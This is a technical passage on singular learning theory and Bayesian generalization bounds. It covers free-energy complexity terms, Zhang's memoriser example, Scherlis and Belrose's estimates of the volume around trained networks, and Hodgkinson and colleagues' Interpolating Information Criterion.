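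They call these results non-asymptotic, and the inequality holds at finite n, but C1 and C2 can depend on everything except n. For the chain of 20 weights, any C1 and C2 that work for every n ≥ 3 must differ by a factor of more than e⁵⁰, so the bounds allow errors of 50 nats for a model with λ = ½. Their version for noisy data also assumes that the random function in the noise stays bounded as n grows, and a network that can memorise its training set violates this assumption.

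Bhattacharya and colleagues also study mean-field approximations, which treat the parameters as independent under the posterior. These give an upper bound of λ log n + C on the noise-free complexity term, with C again independent of n. This is surprising because the parameters are far from independent under the posterior near a singularity. For the loss a²b², for example, the posterior lies along the a and b axes. The bound omits the log log n term, and they show that for two parameters mean-field approximations can't recover it.

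### From total cost to prediction error

The complexity term also has a direct meaning for prediction. By the identity from the first section, each new sample adds the entropy S plus the current generalization error to the expected free energy. With no data the free energy is zero, so adding up the first n steps gives

E[F_n] − nS = E[G_0] + E[G_1] + … + E[G_(n−1)].

When the model contains the true distribution, the left-hand side is the expected complexity term. The volume bound therefore limits the total prediction error over the first n samples, and dividing the bound by n limits the average error per sample. If the true parameters are drawn from the prior, the expected error cannot increase with more samples, so the expected error after n samples is also at most the complexity term divided by n.

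The error at the current n is the slope of the free energy, which λ̂ estimates. The derivative of the noise-free complexity term with respect to n is the average of K(w) under the density proportional to exp(−nK(w))φ(w). At any n, this average equals λ̂/n, with λ̂ computed from the population loss at β = 1. Watanabe's formula for the generalization error, λ/n, is the special case in which λ̂ has reached its limit λ.

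One can check the relation on a quadratic loss. Let each direction have a standard normal prior, and let each sample measure every direction independently, with precision h_i in direction i. After n samples, the posterior variance in direction i is 1/(1 + nh_i), and the expected error on the next sample is

½ Σ log(1 + h_i/(1 + nh_i)).

When each h_i/(1 + nh_i) is small, the sum is approximately ½ Σ h_i/(1 + nh_i), because log(1 + x) ≈ x for small x. This is the earlier quadratic formula for λ̂, with β = 1 and γ = 1, divided by n.

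One numerical check uses ten directions with curvature 1, ten with curvature 0.0001, and 10,000 samples. The exact error on the next sample is 0.00074992 nats, almost equal to λ̂/n, which is 0.00074995. The learning coefficient λ is 10, so λ/n is 0.001, a third too high. The complexity term totals 49.5 nats, while λ̂ log n is 69, about 20 nats too high, and λ log n is 92.

At the default temperature setting, β = 1/log n, λ̂ falls from 7.5 to 5.5, which makes the predicted error 27 per cent too low. That default is designed for the free energy, so a sampler used to predict test loss should run at β = 1.

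In the model that depends only on |w|², the total complexity term can be large even when the term's slope is small. With the standard normal prior, the term averages 0.003 nats per sample over the first million samples. The error on the next sample is then about 0.0000006 nats, some 5,000 times below that average, and the small λ̂ predicts this error correctly.

The relation requires that a single sample change the posterior only a little, which can fail when d exceeds n. In the regression with 1,000 weights and 100 random inputs, the error on the next sample was 3.4 nats. There, λ̂/n is 4.95 when computed from the population loss and 0.5, the ceiling at an exact fit, when computed from the training loss. A λ̂/n that is not far below one is a reason to distrust the prediction, as is a training-loss λ̂ near its ceiling.

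### What the bound does not promise about a single network

All of these statements concern the Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior. Zhang gives an example in which this average predicts well but the single most probable model does not. The true distribution is uniform on 2m points, with m far larger than n. The prior puts probability ¼ on the true distribution and divides the rest among 2ⁿ others, each uniform on a randomly chosen half of the points.

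Each rival has a probability of about 2^(−n) of covering all n samples, so on average about one rival does. The likelihood of a rival that covers the sample is 2ⁿ times that of the truth, because it spreads its probability over half as many points. Its prior probability is 3/2ⁿ times that of the truth, so its posterior probability is three times as high. It has memorised the sample, and it assigns probability zero to half of all possible new observations.

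The volume bound holds at any dimension and sample size. The truth has prior probability ¼, so the Bayesian average's total prediction error over the n samples is at most log 4, or 1.39 nats. Zhang shows that choosing the single most probable model still picks a memoriser at least 39 per cent of the time, however large n is. A trained network is a single model, and a small complexity term does not by itself rule out that it is a memoriser.

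Softening the likelihood, by raising it to any power β below one, restores the guarantee. Zhang proves that a random draw from the softened posterior is close to the truth on average, in a divergence that stays finite here. At β = ½, the average divergence is at most 4/n times the noise-free complexity term for n/2 samples. In the example, softening multiplies the memoriser's advantage by 2^(−n/2), or about 10⁻¹⁵ at 100 samples.

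### Measuring the volume around a trained network

The volume bound is useful for real networks only if someone can estimate the volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) attempt this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, where they ask how likely a random initialisation is to land on a network that behaves like a given trained one. Unlike users of the learning coefficient, they try to estimate the volume itself, over the full range of cutoffs.

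Their neighbourhood contains the weights one can reach from the trained network in a straight line without the outputs diverging by more than a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence. They pick a random direction, find the distance to the cutoff by binary search, and repeat for 100 to 3,000 directions. The volume is proportional to the average of the d-th power of this distance. They then weight the volume by the Gaussian distribution that generates the initial weights, because some directions do not affect the outputs and would otherwise make the volume infinite.

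For a Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). Its negative log is 829 million nats, or about 27 nats per parameter. The classical penalty of ½ log n per parameter is only 13 nats for n = 189 billion tokens.

Very little of the 829 million depends on the cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose find that the volume changes with the cutoff roughly as its d/2 power, so raising the cutoff from 0.01 nats to 1 nat would remove about 71 million nats, under a tenth of the total. The rest is the constant in front of the power law, the part of the free energy that λ log n omits. The earlier Pythia study's figures, λ̂ = 300 and 92 million training sequences, give λ̂ log n of about 5,500 nats. The two calculations use different losses and cutoffs, so they need not agree, but cutoffs alone are unlikely to explain a 150,000-fold difference.

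Averaging over random directions gives an unbiased estimate of the volume, but a few extremely rare directions dominate the average, and a practical sample almost never contains them. Scherlis and Belrose describe the plain estimate as typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. For an ellipsoid, the distance in a random direction depends on the harmonic mean of the squared radii, while the true volume depends on their geometric mean. If an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has half its radii equal to 1 and half equal to 100, the geometric mean radius is 10, but the distance in a random direction is typically about 1.41. The estimated log volume is then too low by about 1,960 nats.

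To reduce the bias, they sample flat directions more often and correct for having done so, using the Adam optimiser's running averages of squared gradients as a guide to which weights are flat. This raises the estimates considerably for all three networks they test. The chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of 10^k is at most 10^(−k), so any correction that produces a larger volume is almost certainly an improvement, but nobody knows how far the estimates still fall below the true volume. As a slower check, they suggest sampling at a series of temperatures to compute the integral of λ̂ from earlier.

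The d/2 slope does not show that the learning coefficient of these networks is d/2. If the divergence is quadratic along a line, the distance to the cutoff grows as the square root of the cutoff, and raising that distance to the power d gives a slope of d/2 however many directions are flat. The slope would differ only at distances large enough for the Gaussian weighting to matter. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the difference between their result and published λ̂ values either to their use of divergence instead of training loss or to the Gaussian weighting.

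For all its bias, the estimate gives a usable guarantee. Omit the last step of the volume bound's proof, the expectation over data, and the result holds for one fixed data set:

F_n ≤ n × (average training loss over a region) − log(prior probability of the region).

The bound holds for any region, including a neighbourhood found after training, and underestimating the region's probability only loosens the bound. Although the 829 million nats are a large total, they come to 0.004 nats per token over the 189 billion tokens. If the neighbouring networks also have a training loss close to the trained network's, the bound is tight enough to be informative for this model.

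The method also ranks networks sensibly when d exceeds n. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and pushed one to perform badly on a separate set of images while still fitting its training data. This "poisoned" network had the smaller volume at the end of training, even when they measured volume only on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. Earlier in training it had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's validation loss and poison loss diverged.

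### Counting outputs instead of parameters

Hodgkinson and colleagues take a different approach for networks that fit their data exactly. They use the change of variables described earlier to replace the d parameters with the N outputs on the training inputs. The problem then has as many unknowns as targets, so classical methods can be used again.

In detail, let F(w) be the list of N outputs and J(w) the N × N matrix formed by multiplying the Jacobian of F by its transpose. For wide networks J is known as the neural tangent kernel. With d above N, the prior density of an output vector z is

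π*(z) = ∫ φ(w)/√(det J(w)) dw, over the surface of weights with F(w) = z.

Dividing by √(det J) accounts for how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. Where the response is stronger, a given small range of outputs corresponds to a thinner region of weight space.

Hodgkinson and colleagues then let the noise level go to zero, so that only exact fits count. The free energy becomes −log π*(y), where y is the vector of training labels. To evaluate π*(y), they raise the prior to the power 1/τ, which for a Gaussian prior means scaling its variance by τ, and apply Laplace's method on the surface of exact fits as τ goes to zero. Laplace's method replaces an integral with a Gaussian one around its peak. Let w_p be the peak of the prior and w* the exact fit with the highest prior density. The result is

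F ≈ (1/τ) log(φ(w_p)/φ(w*)) + ½ log det J(w*) + ½ log κ + (N/2) log(2πτ).

Here κ compares the prior's curvature along the surface at w* with its curvature at its peak. Their theorem is printed with πτ in the last term, but the steps of their proof give 2πτ. The difference is the same for every model on the same data.

Choosing the τ that minimises this expression, multiplying by 2/N and dropping constants gives the Interpolating Information Criterion:

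IIC = log log(φ(w_p)/φ(w*)) + (1/N) log det J(w*) + (1/N) log κ − log N.

Lower values are better. The first term penalises a prior that makes the exact fits improbable, the second penalises sharp fits, and the third penalises a mismatch between the shape of the prior and the surface. Neither the parameter count d nor λ appears. At an exact fit of this kind, the training loss has learning coefficient N/2 whatever the network, so λ cannot rank two such networks, and the criterion ranks them by the constants. Multiplying a difference in IIC by N/2 gives the difference in free energy in nats. With 1,000 targets, raising every eigenvalue of J by 10 per cent adds 0.095 to the criterion and 48 nats to the free energy.

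We can check the formula on the regression with 1,000 weights and 100 samples. For typical data, the smallest exact fit has a squared length of 100.1 and the best τ is 1.001. The formula then gives a free energy of 487.3 nats. This matches the true expected value, which is 141.9 nats of entropy plus the complexity term of 345.4. The extra 0.001 in τ comes from label noise, which is counted toward the weights because the formula has no separate term for it.

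This agreement is a best case, because Laplace's method is exact for linear models with Gaussian priors. Hodgkinson and colleagues describe the criterion as non-asymptotic in both d and N, but its error terms vanish only as the noise and τ go to zero. The procedure then sets τ to the value that minimises the free energy, about 1 in the example. For a nonlinear network, the Gaussian approximation covers a surface of d − N dimensions, and the theorem does not bound how the error grows with that number. Watanabe's expansion has the same gap, except that its limit is in the sample size.

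Its assumptions also exclude some familiar models. The highest-density exact fit must be unique, and the prior must curve there in every direction along the surface of exact fits. A model that depends only on |w|², with one sample and a Gaussian prior, fails both conditions. Its exact fits form a sphere on which the prior density is constant, so there is no unique w* and κ is zero. The formula for π* still holds and reduces to a known density for |w|², but the criterion does not exist. Linear networks with several hidden units have the same problem, because rotating the hidden units changes neither the function nor a Gaussian prior.

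The network must also be able to fit any small change in the labels. The earlier network with 1,000 hidden units that square their input cannot do this for 1,000 samples because its function has only 66 degrees of freedom. The criterion therefore applies where λ grows with the data, while the small-coefficient defence works best for models like this one, where λ stays fixed.

The criterion does not cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy. For these, Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest substituting the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

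Their only experiment uses linear regression on random nonlinear features of 1,000 handwritten digits, averaged over 100 subsamples, and involves no trained neural network. They plot the classical criterion for models with fewer parameters than data and their own for larger ones. With the region around d = N left out, the combined curve rises and then falls, as the test error does. They call reproducing this shape a litmus test for any criterion of this kind.
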